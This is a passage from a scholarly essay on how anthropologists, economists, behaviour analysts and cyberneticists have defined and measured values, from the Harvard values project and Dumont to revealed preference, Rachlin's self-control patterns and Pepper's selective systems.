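Kluckhohn recommended recording ridicule, gossip and how hard people worked for things, as well as praise, blame and choices. His favourite example of a choice was the response to a severe drought. In 1951 he wrote that two of the groups responded mainly with technology, two with more ceremonies, and one with passive acceptance.

The sociologist Hawley (1976) summarises Vogt and Roberts's report in *Value as a Sociological Concept*. The Zuni and Navajo held more ceremonies, the Mormons held prayer meetings, and the Spanish-Americans did nothing. The Texans proposed to seed the clouds and asked the governor for money. Vogt and Roberts concluded that each group had responded "in terms of its distinctive value orientation".

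Another possible explanation is that the groups valued rain equally but disagreed about what brings it. Kluckhohn recognised this problem, but replied that all five groups believed both that human effort helps and that supernatural powers can intervene, so the weight each gave to the two reflected a judgement about what was appropriate. The groups could still have held different factual beliefs, however, about how much effort helps and how often prayers work. Kluckhohn also acknowledged that the groups differed in equipment and capital. Farmers who prayed instead of seeding clouds may have been unable to afford seeding rather than opposed to it.

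Hawley's main complaint was that the argument is circular. He found no indication of how Vogt and Roberts distinguished a group's values from the rest of its culture, or how they identified those values independently of the behaviour they were supposed to explain. He also said that Vogt and Roberts ignored the groups' histories. Like Adler twenty years earlier, he advised sociologists to study only behaviour, and he was content to leave values to the humanities.

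The complaint applies to the drought as Hawley describes it, but not to everything the project did. Thomas O'Dea, who studied the Mormons, started from their theology. Mormons believed that people advance by mastering matter through learning and experience, so he inferred that they would value education and work highly. They also believed that God made people to have joy, but they took life seriously, so he expected them to value recreation and pursue it seriously. Kluckhohn reported that evidence on Mormon life supported these inferences. Hawley wanted evidence of a value that was separate from the conduct, and the doctrines provide it. The support would be stronger if O'Dea had known less about Mormons when he made the inferences.

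In the article by Williams and Albert, Ethel Albert explains the model she devised for the project to describe each group's values in full. She first listed the particular things and events that people judged good or bad from day to day, then their virtues, vices and rules of conduct, then the few central values that together defined the good life, and finally the premises they took for granted. The central concern of the Navajo was to preserve or restore harmony in the universe, and they judged actions mainly by their consequences. The central concern of the Zuni was stability, which they sought through control, order and ceremony. The Spanish-Americans combined religion, custom and fatalism, and accepted duty and authority as grounds for judgement. The Texans admired high ideals but assumed that nobody would live up to them.

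These sketches are informative, but it is hard to say how much any two of them differ. Even the vocabulary is difficult to compare. Albert points out that the Navajo word *hozoni* covers what English speakers would separately call beautiful, useful, spiritual, pleasant and good.

### Five questions for every culture

Florence Kluckhohn and Fred Strodtbeck tried to solve this by asking the same questions of each group. Their book *Variations in Value Orientations* (1961) assumes that every people has to answer a few basic questions, that only a few answers are possible, and that every society contains some support for each answer. Societies differ in how they rank the answers.

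| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What is human nature like? | Evil; neutral or mixed; good (and in each case changeable or not) |
| How do people stand to nature and the supernatural? | Subject to them; in harmony with them; master of them |
| Which time matters most? | Past; present; future |
| What is the best kind of activity? | Being; developing oneself; doing |
| How should people relate to one another? | By descent and seniority; as a group of equals; as individuals |

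On the question of time, the Spanish-Americans ranked the present first, then the future, then the past. The Texans and Mormons ranked the future first, then the present, then the past. The Zuni and Navajo ranked the present first, then the past, then the future. The five groups produced three of the six possible rankings, and no group put the past first.

This is a common basis of comparison, but a narrow one. The Zuni and Navajo have the same result on the question of time, although Albert's sketches of them differ a good deal. Several of the questions are also about what the world is like rather than what is desirable. The encyclopedia article *Values Theory and Research* reports Kluckhohn and Strodtbeck's view that Americans value individual effort and reward because they believe that human nature is good and that individuals can get what they want. If so, a change in those beliefs might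 change what Americans value, and a survey that combines beliefs and values could not easily show which came first.

According to the entry on value in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, by Joel Robbins and Julian Sommerschuh, anthropologists commonly remember the Harvard project as a failure because it never found a way to compare whole value systems. The entry gives several explanations. Roy D'Andrade thought the researchers had no way to decide how many values they needed to consider. The project's best-known book, *People of Rimrock*, came out in 1966, after interest in values had faded. Louis Dumont and, later, David Graeber thought the researchers had listed values without a theory of how a society's values relate to one another.

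An example from Williams suggests why the last of these is important. People in one society may think of freedom as something they enjoy within a proper order of authority, while people in another associate it with equality. People in both societies would tick "freedom" on a questionnaire but mean different things by it.

Clyde Kluckhohn had hoped that some values would turn out to be universal. Benedict had argued that people's standards vary from one extreme to the other, even about killing. Kluckhohn answered that every culture condemns killing, indiscriminate lying and stealing within the in-group. He called these values "conditional absolutes" and suggested that societies without such rules may not have survived. But he allowed that cultures differ over who belongs to the in-group. Myrdal's landowners differed from their critics on this point, though they could have agreed to everything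 on Kluckhohn's list.

### Dumont's ranked oppositions

Dumont, a French anthropologist who worked on India, supplied the theory of relations that he thought the Harvard project lacked. Earlier structuralists had described cultures as sets of paired opposites, such as raw and cooked or male and female, and treated the members of each pair as equals. Dumont observed that people usually rank one above the other. The higher member can also stand for the whole pair, a relation he called encompassment. For example, English speakers use "man" for a male person and "mankind" for everybody.

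He held that everything else in a culture ranks according to how much it helps achieve the culture's paramount value. In the Hindu caste system, as he described it, that value is purity. Brahmans, the priestly caste, rank highest because they are purest, and the so-called Untouchables rank lowest. A king has far more power than a Brahman but ranks below him because purity is more important than power.

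In politics, however, the king ranks above the Brahman. Dumont saw no contradiction in this, because he thought that an ideology, his word for a society's whole system of ideas and values, has several levels, and that a ranking can reverse from one level to another. The levels are themselves ranked, with religion above politics, so the Brahman remains superior overall.

This gives an observer something definite to compare, since two societies may recognise the same values but differ in which is paramount and where the rankings reverse. But an observer can rescue any ranking by adding another level whenever the facts contradict it, much as a theorist can keep adding exceptions to the landowner's honesty. To prevent this, the observer needs evidence that the people themselves treat the occasion of the reversal as separate. A distinct ceremony in which Brahmans regularly defer to the king would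 be good evidence, unlike a single case of a Brahman giving way to an armed king.

Critics have also said that Dumont made cultures look too tidy and unchanging. Robbins and Sommerschuh think this is partly unfair, given the reversals, and they describe two revisions. Knut Rio and Olaf Smedal treat the ranking as a continuing process in which people extend a dominant value to new areas, as when they apply market standards outside the economy. Robbins drew on Max Weber, who thought that spheres such as politics, religion and art have conflicting ultimate ends, with nothing to rank them. In 2013 Robbins proposed that anthropologists investigate whether each society has one value that organises the rest or several that compete.

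For Dumont, values exist in the structure of a people's ideas and do not depend on any individual's attitudes. A Hindu child, for example, is born into a ranking that he or she did not create. Dumont therefore treats values as patterns, but patterns in distinctions and their order more than in conduct. His account does not explain why Untouchables should care about purity at all, when the ranking puts them at the bottom.

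### What people's activity produces

A group of anthropologists associated with the University of Chicago instead began their study of values with what people do. Nancy Munn studied Gawa, an island off Papua New Guinea whose people took part in the kula, a long-distance exchange of shell valuables among islanders. Gawans wanted above all to become famous on other islands, which they achieved by getting their names attached to well-known shells.

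Gaining fame took a long series of exchanges. A Gawan who grew more food than he ate could give some of it away and eventually obtain a canoe. Canoes could be exchanged for minor shells, and those for better ones. Someone who ate all his own food could not start. Gawans therefore saw lightness in a body as a good sign, and heaviness and stillness as bad signs, because they suggested that the person had eaten what he should have given away. In Munn's account, fame is valuable because of the whole sequence of actions people take to gain it, and an islander can see something of that sequence in a shell or a body.

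Terence Turner, who worked among the Kayapo of the Amazon, adapted Karl Marx's theory that the value of a product depends on labour. He took Marx to mean the proportion of a society's total labour that goes into the product, rather than the number of hours. Turner thought that the Kayapo worked mainly to produce people, through upbringing and ritual, rather than goods for sale. More of this work had gone into elders than into anyone else, so elders had the greatest value. Only they had the right to perform certain kinds of chanting and oratory, which Turner compared to money because both represent value in a form that people can see and pursue.

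David Graeber built a general theory on these studies in 2001. Value, he wrote, "is the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves". People put their energy into what they think important, so the share of its creative energy that a society puts into something is the measure of its value. If *e*(*x*) is the creative energy that goes into *x* in a year and *E* is the total, then

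value of *x* = *e*(*x*) / *E*.

In Graeber's example, if Americans spend 7 per cent of their creative energy in a year on making cars, that share measures how important cars are to them. If the 7 per cent went into ten million identical cars, each would have a value of 0.0000007 per cent.

This measure provides the common scale that the Harvard researchers never found. Any society's shares add up to 100 per cent, however rich or poor it is, so an anthropologist could in principle compare the shares that the Zuni and the Texans gave to ritual. But the anthropologist would first have to decide what counts as one activity. Zuni priests, for example, held retreats to bring rain for the crops, and that time could be entered under either religion or farming.

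Kluckhohn had already objected to a similar proposal by the sociologist George Lundberg and the psychologist Clark Hull, who suggested measuring values by how people spend their time, money and effort. He argued that striving shows a value only if the person thinks the goal is worth wanting. Another weakness of Graeber's measure, which Dewey's shares, is that it varies with how difficult the goal is to achieve. If carmakers install machines that halve the work, the share of energy going into cars falls, even if Americans want them just as much.

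Coercion raises a further problem. A sharecropper in Myrdal's South put most of his working energy into cotton, and his landlord took much of the proceeds. The share of energy that went into cotton measures how important it was in the life of the region, but it does not show how much of that work reflected what the tenant cared about and how much the landlord could make him do. As a Marxist, Turner had a way to discuss exploitation, which he thought also occurred in non-capitalist societies. Graeber's phrase "their own actions" fits less well when someone else decides what people do.

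### Why anyone cares

Robbins and Sommerschuh argue that neither Dumont nor Graeber fully explains motivation. Dumont described the ranking of values in a culture without explaining how it moves individuals to act. This gap is serious if people have to keep a culture going by their own actions, and it also makes changes in the ranking hard to understand.

Graeber's explanation was that things which represent value, such as money or kula shells, also make people want them. Wages represent the importance of a worker's labour, and the worker does the labour to get the wages. But this assumes that people already want money. Some people in the same society care more about academic reputation, and Graeber had to explain the difference. One traditional answer is that a person's place in the social structure makes some things attractive and not others. Graeber could not easily give this answer, because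 he held that structures are "really just patterns of action" and rejected the idea that they exist beforehand and guide what people do.

Robbins's own answer comes from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. When people take part in a ritual together, they can come to share an excitement that Durkheim called collective effervescence. They feel in the presence of something greater than themselves and their private desires, and they come to associate this feeling with whatever the ritual celebrates, which then becomes a value for them. Robbins adds that people also acquire values from admired individuals and from myths and other stories.

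A ritual is a pattern of collective conduct, but in Durkheim's view it creates a value only because of what the participants feel. Someone who performs the ritual every week but feels nothing has not acquired the value. Robbins can therefore agree with the pattern theorists about where values come from and how they spread, and with the inner-state account about what it takes for a person to hold one.

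The reply also helps with part of the problem of authority by explaining why a value can seem to make demands on people, rather than being just one more thing they want. It does not show that the demands are justified, since people at a rally for a terrible cause can feel the same excitement.

It is less clear why people who attend the same rituals and hear the same stories end up with different values. Robbins answers that every culture has more than one value and nobody can pursue them all at once, so people have to compromise, and they do so differently. Robbins and Sommerschuh themselves raise a difficulty with this answer. If Dumont is right that a culture ranks its values, its members presumably hear about the highest ones most often or forcefully, and should absorb the ranking too. If they do absorb it, Robbins has not explained why their values differ. If they do not, a follower of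 Dumont has to explain what makes the ranking theirs when many of them rank the values differently.

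## Values as patterns of choice and time use, 1938 to the present

Anyone who says that a culture ranks its values has to explain whose ranking it is when the members disagree. Economists usually avoid this problem by attributing rankings only to individuals and inferring each person's ranking from their choices. The American economist Paul Samuelson began this approach in 1938. He wanted to free the theory of consumer demand "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", a phrase quoted by the economist Isaac. Nobody knew how to measure utility, the satisfaction that goods supposedly gave people, so Samuelson proposed to start from purchases, much as Adler later proposed to start from conduct. By 1947 Samuelson had relaxed this position and accepted that the two approaches could complement each other.

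"Revealed preference" now refers to a set of mathematical tools, a rule that economists should use only evidence about choices, and a claim about what preferences are. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) describes this last claim as the view that preferences "are just patterns in choice-behavior". Economists can say exactly which patterns count as preferences, which Benedict could not do for Zuni sobriety. A preference compares two options, so it differs from a value such as honesty. But a person's preferences include how much money he would give up to deal honestly, and a pattern theorist might hold that valuing honesty is little more than having such preferences.

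### When choices form a ranking

Suppose that on Monday apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper spends £10 on two apples and four pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends £10 on four apples and two pears. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only £8.

If someone buys one basket when she could have afforded another, economists say she has directly revealed a preference for the first. On Monday the shopper revealed a preference for (2,4) over (4,2), and on Tuesday she revealed the opposite. Assuming she would rather have more fruit than less, she cannot be indifferent between the two, because on Monday she could have bought (4,2) and had £2 left for more fruit. No ranking of baskets therefore fits both purchases.

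Samuelson's original condition ruled out direct conflicts between two baskets. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains, in which someone reveals a preference for A over B, for B over C, and so on. Economists now mostly use a version called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which also allows for indifference. It requires that if a chain of choices leads from A to B, A cost at least as much as B when the person bought B.

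The economist Sydney Afriat devised an index of how serious a violation is. If the shopper had only 0.8 of her £10 to spend each day, she would have £8, exactly the price of the other basket. She could then be indifferent between the two, and the conflict would disappear. At any higher fraction the conflict remains, so her efficiency index is 0.8. An index of 1 means that her choices are consistent or that a tiny change would make them so.

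Afriat had shown in 1967 that GARP is also sufficient. If a finite list of purchases satisfies it, there is a well-behaved ranking on which the person always bought the best basket she could afford. His method looks for a score *U*ₜ for the basket *x*ₜ bought on each occasion, and a positive number *λ*ₜ for how much an extra pound would have added to the score. With *p*ₜ for the prices, these numbers must satisfy, for every pair of occasions *s* and *t*,

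*U*ₛ ≤ *U*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).

If a basket would have cost a shopper £1 more than the one she bought, its score can exceed her basket's score by at most the value to her of an extra pound. Scores and pound values that meet this condition across all her purchases exist if and only if the purchases satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). An economist can use these numbers to build a rule that scores every possible basket.

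Suppose the shopper had bought (4,3) on Monday and (3,4) on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost £11 on the other day, more than she had, so her choices are consistent. They fit a rule that scores a basket of *a* apples and *b* pears as the smaller of *a* + 2*b* and 2*a* + *b*. Both baskets score 10, and nothing else she could have afforded on either day scores higher. If we add 0.5 to 2*a* + *b*, the rule still fits, but (3,4) now scores higher than (4,3). Her purchases therefore don't show which basket she would choose if both were free. Afriat's theorem guarantees that consistent choices fit some ranking, but they usually fit many, which can give different predictions about choices she has not yet made.

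The shopper who violated GARP still has a pattern. On both days she bought four of the more expensive fruit and two of the cheaper. Perhaps she takes a high price as a sign of quality, or wants to impress her guests. If an economist describes her options as amounts of the more expensive and the cheaper fruit, she made the same choice twice and the inconsistency disappears. But whether to describe them that way depends on what she cares about, which is what the economist was hoping to learn from her choices.

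### Whether generosity fits a ranking

GARP also applies to what people give away. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested it on 176 economics students. Each student made eight decisions, or eleven in the last of the five sessions, about how to divide tokens with another, anonymous student. Each decision involved 40 to 100 tokens, and a token was worth one to four points, often a different number to the giver and to the recipient. The experimenters picked one of each student's decisions at random and paid it out at ten cents a point.

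Varying the value of a token changed how many points the chooser gave up for each point the recipient got. The table shows how students with different aims would respond in two of the decisions, with the chooser's points listed first and the recipient's second.

| Tokens to divide | Chooser wants the most for himself | Chooser wants equal payoffs | Chooser wants the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
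| 60, worth 1 point if kept and 2 if passed on | 60 and 0 | 40 and 40 | 0 and 120 |
| 40, worth 3 points if kept and 1 if passed on | 120 and 0 | 30 and 30 | 120 and 0 |

In the second decision, a student who wants the largest total keeps everything, as a selfish student does. An observer can tell them apart only when the recipient would gain more from a gift than the giver would lose.

Forty students always kept everything, 25 always equalised the payoffs, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them. The remaining 57 per cent fitted none of these patterns exactly, but Andreoni and Miller could group them by the closest one. Eighteen students violated at least one of the consistency conditions. In most of these cases a tiny change in one choice would have removed the violations, and only three students had an efficiency index below 0.95, Andreoni and Miller's threshold.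 The lowest index was 0.83, slightly higher than that of the shopper in the fruit example.

To check whether random choices would also pass the test, Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 students who chose at random. About 78 per cent of them violated the conditions over eight decisions, and about 95 per cent over eleven. The 40 selfish students in the experiment could not have failed, because always taking the most for oneself is automatically consistent. But the other 136 students, who gave something away, were also highly consistent, and only 3 of them had serious violations.

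Some students preferred that both people have less. In the last session, Andreoni and Miller fixed the division of the tokens and let students choose how much each token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. When the chooser got 10 tokens and the other person got 130, 7 of the 34 students chose less than ten cents, giving up some money themselves but costing the other person much more. Eight students reduced the value at least once. A well-behaved ranking that includes a dislike of inequality could account for the choices of four of them, but not the other four.

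Eckel's review of the experiment's influence credits it with first establishing that people differ markedly in their preferences for giving. Andreoni and Miller also used their estimated rankings to predict cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma they had run earlier, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The rankings implied that between 6 and 22 per cent of players would cooperate, and 20 per cent did. The predicted range is wide, but theories of values should be tested in new circumstances in this way.

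When a token was worth the same to both people, the students gave away 23 per cent on average, but Andreoni and Miller note that two experiments with stricter anonymity found only 9 and 15 per cent. People seem to care about who might find out what they gave, and an observer who describes their options only as sums of money will miss this.

### What the chooser believes

Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado cream. Someone unaware of his mistake would naturally infer that he likes wasabi, but he will not want another spoonful. Beck takes this example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. The philosopher Daniel Hausman had earlier argued that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. For Hausman, a preference is a "total subjective comparative evaluation", a person's ranking of the options in light of everything he considers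 relevant. On this account, preferences are inner states that cause choices only together with beliefs.

An observer cannot learn Sam's belief from the spoonful either, because someone who loved wasabi and knew what it was would also have eaten it. The observer needs some idea of what Sam wants to work out what he believes, and vice versa. A later theorem about machines that infer rewards from behaviour concerns a related difficulty. The same problem arises in politics. *Private and Public Preferences* points out that a man who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than not, which is a truism. He may not want a change of government, and may only believe that it is dangerous to stay out of the riot.

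Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists need to know about beliefs, but only to describe the options. If we describe Sam as choosing to eat what he took to be avocado cream, his choice reveals nothing about his preference for wasabi. According to Beck, Thoma sets two conditions. The description must agree with what the person believes about the options, and it must include any feature that would change the choice if the person believed it was absent. By the second condition, an economist should include the price of the fruit in describing the shopper's options if she would have chosen differently had she not believed the pears were expensive.

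Beck replies that this condition reintroduces preferences under another name. Price changes what the shopper buys because she cares about it in some way, so an economist who looks for the features that would change her choices is looking for what she cares about. This seems right, though a defender of revealed preference can answer that facts about what would change a choice are still facts about choices, including choices nobody makes. But such facts are dispositions, so this answer gives up Samuelson's hope of relying only on actual purchases.

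Thoma also argues against treating preferences as mental states. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) gives the example of someone who drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and thinks tea will make her less nervous. To find a consistent preference here, an economist has to describe the options in detail, such as coffee on a morning with no meeting and with enough left for a flatmate. Thoma doubts that people usually form attitudes to anything so specific before they choose. Thoma thinks it is better to regard the preferences in economic models as summaries of actual or hypothetical choices. Economists can then apply the same models to people who deliberate, people who act from habit, and even pigeons.

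Thoma agrees that we ordinarily explain the woman's choices by broader attitudes, such as her liking for coffee and her wish to stay calm, and that we infer these attitudes from the pattern of her choices. A wish to stay calm is much more like a value than a preference for tea on one morning is. Thoma therefore makes the constitutive claim about preferences but only the evidential claim about the attitudes that most resemble values, so someone could accept Thoma's whole defence and still hold that values are inner states.

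Beck identifies a preference with whatever mechanism in the person produces her choices. An economist who had watched the woman only on mornings without a meeting would conclude that she always prefers coffee. This conclusion fits everything she has done but is wrong about the mechanism, which would make her choose tea when she has a meeting. Beck's example is a good reason not to identify preferences with a person's past choices. It is a weaker objection to Thoma's definition, which also covers what people would choose.

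Many philosophers also complain that if preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, the preference cannot explain the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can show how one choice fits into a pattern with many others, without citing a cause. The economist Ian Little made a similar point in 1949, in a passage quoted by Thoma, when he wrote, "The terrain of England really is explained by a map of England." Once someone has surveyed the land, a map can show a walker what is behind the next hill, but it doesn't explain why the hill is there. When people ask why a student shared her tokens equally, they often want to know what caused her choice.

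### Commitment

In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing one option even though they believe another would leave them better off. He contrasted this with sympathy, in which another person's welfare affects one's own. Suppose two of Andreoni and Miller's students always divide the payoffs equally. One enjoys other people's good fortune, while the other would happily keep the money but thinks it would be unfair. Their choices fit the same ranking, but sharing affects their welfare differently. Sen thought a single ranking could not represent a person's choices, welfare and moral judgements at once.

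Hausman accepts that people act on moral reasons, but he treats a preference as a total evaluation, which already includes those reasons. On this view the second student does what she prefers overall, and nobody acts against their preferences. Economists can define preference this way, but then they cannot tell from a preference for equal shares whether someone cares about the recipient or only about doing her duty.

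Further choices might distinguish the two students. The experimenter could offer each of them a slightly smaller sum to leave before the division, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never hear about it. The student who thinks only that unequal division is unfair might take the money, while the sympathetic student would presumably stay. An observer of conduct can therefore detect commitment, but has to look beyond the kind of choice in which it first appeared.

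### Value as a share of time

Behaviourist psychologists studied what people and animals do over hours rather than which basket they buy. In 1969 William Baum and Howard Rachlin proposed that the relative value of two activities equals the relative time spent on them:

*T*₁ / *T*₂ = *V*₁ / *V*₂.

If someone with a free hour reads for 40 minutes and watches television for 20, then *T*₁/*T*₂ is 40/20, or 2, so reading was worth twice as much to her as television during that hour.

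Their evidence came from pigeons in a chamber where each side delivered food at irregular intervals while the bird stood there. The ratio of the time a pigeon spent on the left to the time it spent on the right was proportional to the corresponding ratio of food, apart from a constant bias towards the right. Because the experimenters controlled the food, they could estimate the value of each side without looking at where the pigeon stood, so their explanation was not circular. Nobody controls the rewards of reading in this way. If the 40 minutes are the only evidence of its value, the equation merely defines value as time and does not explain the time spent reading.

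Baum later argued that behaviour consists of activities that extend over time, rather than separate responses. Watching television is hard to divide into single responses, and people work for salaries that arrive long after the work. Baum's view is almost the reverse of Adler's search for the smallest meaningful piece of behaviour. It suits values better, since one evening with a book is little evidence of how much someone values reading.

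Time is still a poor measure of many values. Most people spend far longer watching television than brushing their teeth, but would choose to lose television if they had to give one up for good. Economists would say that people divide their time so that the last minute of each activity is worth about the same, which doesn't show how much each activity is worth as a whole. The equation also assumes that people can switch activities when they like, as the pigeons could, so a sharecropper's hours in the cotton are a problem for it, as they are for Graeber's measure.

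### Patterns that take years

Rachlin later applied the idea to much longer stretches of life. In *The Science of Self-Control* (2000) and elsewhere, he treated self-control as a conflict between a single act and a pattern of acts. For example, an evening without alcohol might be worth 10 points to a man, minus one point for each of the previous ten evenings on which he drank. A drink adds 3 points to any evening, so he will always enjoy tonight more if he drinks. But if he drinks every evening, each is worth only 3 points, compared with 10 if he never drinks.

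Sobriety is therefore very valuable to him, although it is not the more attractive choice on any single evening. It is also hard to begin, because after ten evenings of drinking, his first evening without a drink is worth nothing, compared with 3 points if he drinks as usual. Rachlin thought that people overcome this by keeping to a pattern and refusing to decide each case separately. In his view, valuing sobriety consists in how the man lives over months or years, not in an inner resolution that defeats his craving.

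A pattern theorist can therefore describe failure as a break in a pattern. If a man stays sober for a year and then gets drunk at a wedding, the drink can count as a lapse without any appeal to a hidden belief. This account works less well for someone who drinks every night and desperately wants to stop, because he has no pattern of sobriety to break. Rachlin could point to his promises and failed attempts, but if the man has given up trying, he is like the prisoner who longs for freedom and does nothing about it.

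In 2002 Rachlin extended the account to altruism, using the example of a woman who runs into a burning building to save someone else's child. No reward she could expect would be worth the risk. Rachlin held that the act belongs to a pattern of altruistic conduct that is valuable over a lifetime, even though she would often do better by making an exception. Someone hoping for a reward might run into the same building, and to tell the two apart we would have to see how each behaves when no reward is likely.

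This partly answers Sen's objection, because commitment looks irrational only if we consider each act on its own. But Sen's committed person may act without expecting any gain, even over a lifetime. If the woman dies in the fire, she cannot benefit later. Rachlin presumably has to say that she had learned to help people in general, and did so this time without working out whether she would benefit. That may be true, but it explains how she came to act this way better than it explains what she cared about when she did.

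### Values in acceptance and commitment therapy

Behaviour analysts have also defined values for use with patients. Acceptance and commitment therapy encourages people to pursue what matters to them even when they have painful thoughts and feelings. Its best-known definition of values comes from the psychologist Kelly Wilson and the writer Troy DuFrene. *Behavioral Definition of Values* gives it as "freely chosen, verbally constructed consequences of ongoing, dynamic, evolving patterns of activity". Values in this sense establish the activity's main reinforcers (consequences that make the behaviour they follow more likely), which come from taking part in the activity itself.

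A father might read his son the same story for the fortieth time, though it bores him and the boy may not thank him. He finds the reading rewarding in itself because he sees it as part of being an attentive father. If he does similar things on other days, such as listening to the boy's complaints about school, then being an attentive father is one of his values. He can never complete it, and what it requires will change as his son grows up.

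Taken literally, the definition treats a value as a consequence of the pattern, not as the pattern itself. That consequence depends partly on language, so by this definition leeches do not have values. A pigeon stands on the left because it has found food there, whereas the father can describe a kind of life he has never led, and the description can affect how rewarding he finds tonight's reading. *Behavioral Definition of Values* explains that a "why" of this kind can sustain people where there are no immediate physical rewards. Language therefore has part of the role that Kluckhohn gave to conceptions of the desirable, although behaviour analysts treat speaking and thinking in words as further behaviour.

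Behaviour analysts look for the causes of conduct in a person's history and surroundings, so "freely chosen" cannot mean uncaused. The same explanation contrasts free choice with coercion by outside pressure or passing moods. If the father reads every evening only because his wife would otherwise be angry, his reading does not express this value. A therapist could check by asking him, or by finding out whether he still reads when his wife is away. The condition also excludes the landlord who pays his tenants fairly only because they would otherwise leave.

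If having a value requires an ongoing activity, a prisoner who longs for freedom but does nothing that bears on it does not yet have freedom as a value. This may be sensible in therapy, where the therapist wants to help him find something he can do, such as studying for a trade he could practise outside. It is less plausible as an account of what he cares about now.

Wilson and DuFrene's definition also leaves the choice of values to the patient. This is reasonable in therapy, where therapists would otherwise risk imposing their own values on patients. But a landowner could satisfy every part of the definition if he freely chose getting rich as his value, described cheating his tenants as shrewdness, and came to enjoy it for its own sake.

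## Values as standards that regulate a system, 1943 to 2010

A woman who likes a warm living room may light a fire in January, open a window in July and do nothing in May. Her actions differ, but the room stays at about the same temperature. Someone who recorded only her actions, or the time she spent on each, would miss what they have in common. From the 1940s, engineers, philosophers and biologists developed ideas that apply to such cases. They looked for the state or relation that a system tends to restore after a disturbance, which is the system's regulating standard.

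### Feedback and purpose

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces a short paper they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to this work. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense. People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock's behaviour is not purposeful because its hands do not move towards any final condition.

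They were mainly interested in purposeful behaviour that works by negative feedback, in which an object's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next. A torpedo can work this way by adjusting its course as it travels, but a snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim.

Suppose a device heats and cools a room, and at each step removes half the difference between the current reading and a standard of 20 degrees. If *x*ₙ is the reading at step *n*, then

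*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − ½(*x*ₙ − 20).

Sunshine warms the room to 28 degrees, 8 above the target of 20. The device corrects half the error at each step, so the next readings are 24, 22 and 21. If someone leaves a door open in winter and the room falls to 12, the same rule brings it back through 16, 18 and 19.

A correction that is too strong increases the error. If the device's standard were 20 and it removed two and a half times the error, a reading of 28 would lead to 8, then 38, then −7. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this failure to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient's purpose was to drink, so an observer cannot simply infer a system's standard from the result it produces.

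An observer who cannot see the device's settings needs more than the temperature readings to work out that its standard is 20. The room cooled by 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If each fall continues to be half the one before, the remaining falls will add up to 1 and the room will settle at 20. But a cup of lukewarm tea in a room at 20 degrees could cool from 28 through the same readings, and nothing regulates the tea. To tell the two cases apart, the observer has to see how each responds to a disturbance. If she carries the tea into a garden at 5 degrees, it will cool towards 5. If the weather turns cold, a powerful enough heater will still bring the room back to about 20. The best evidence of a regulating standard is that a system responds differently to different disturbances and ends up in the same state.

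A system can keep to a standard without having a conscious goal. *The Things We Do* gives the examples of a flush toilet and the ancient water clock of Ktesibios, both of which keep the water in a vessel at a constant level. A person's body stays near 37 degrees by sweating and shivering, whether or not the person knows that figure. People can also be wrong about their own standards. A man may say that he keeps his house at 18 degrees to save fuel, but turn up the heating whenever it falls below 20. His espoused standard is 18 degrees and his standard in use is 20.

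A system can have a standard even when it cannot restore anything. If the heating element breaks, the room stays cold, although the dial is still set to 20. The prisoner who longs for freedom but can do nothing about it is in a similar position. An observer could discover the heater's standard by repairing the element, which would test a disposition. She could also open the device and read the dial, but that would treat the standard as an inner state, though not a mental one. Feedback is therefore compatible with both accounts of values, and a theorist still has to say whether the standard is the tendency to return to 20 or the part that produces it.

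Rosenblueth and colleagues did not settle this. They analysed both machines and organisms by their outward behaviour, and admitted that their phrase "may be interpreted" was vague. But they also called the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact", because a person lifting a glass chooses to drink, not which muscles to move.

### Pepper's selective systems

The American philosopher Stephen Pepper extended the analysis of purpose to value. In *Survival Value*, Pepper (1969) called any structure that sorts acts into correct and incorrect ones by its own operation a "selective system". A drive such as thirst is a selective system because it has conditions of satisfaction. Acts that help meet those conditions are correct relative to the drive, and other acts are errors.

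In *On a Descriptive Theory of Value*, Pepper used the example of the shower he had taken that morning. He turned the knob until the water was a little too cold, then a little too hot, then just right. A scale from icy to steaming does not make any temperature better than another. One temperature was right because his body would find it most satisfying at that moment. After a hard game of tennis, the right temperature would have been colder. Pepper concluded that the "ought" in "the water ought to be warmer" is a special sort of "is", which an observer can describe and predict.

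This gives a pattern theorist a better account of failure than Adler's. Adler's view treats every position of the knob as equally part of what Pepper did, while Pepper's treats the first two as mistakes because he went on to correct them. It matters whether the cheating landowner tries to make amends for the same reason. If he never corrects his dishonest settlements but quickly corrects an honest one that cost him money, honesty is not the standard regulating his behaviour.

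Pepper thought that social arrangements select acts in much the same way. Suppose three people share a small hot-water tank. Each wants a long shower, but they need an arrangement that leaves enough hot water for everyone. Soon they complain about anyone who takes too long and thank anyone who waits. A long shower, which was correct for one person's comfort, has become an error in the household. Pepper saw institutions and whole cultures as further selective systems, with stronger rewards and punishments.

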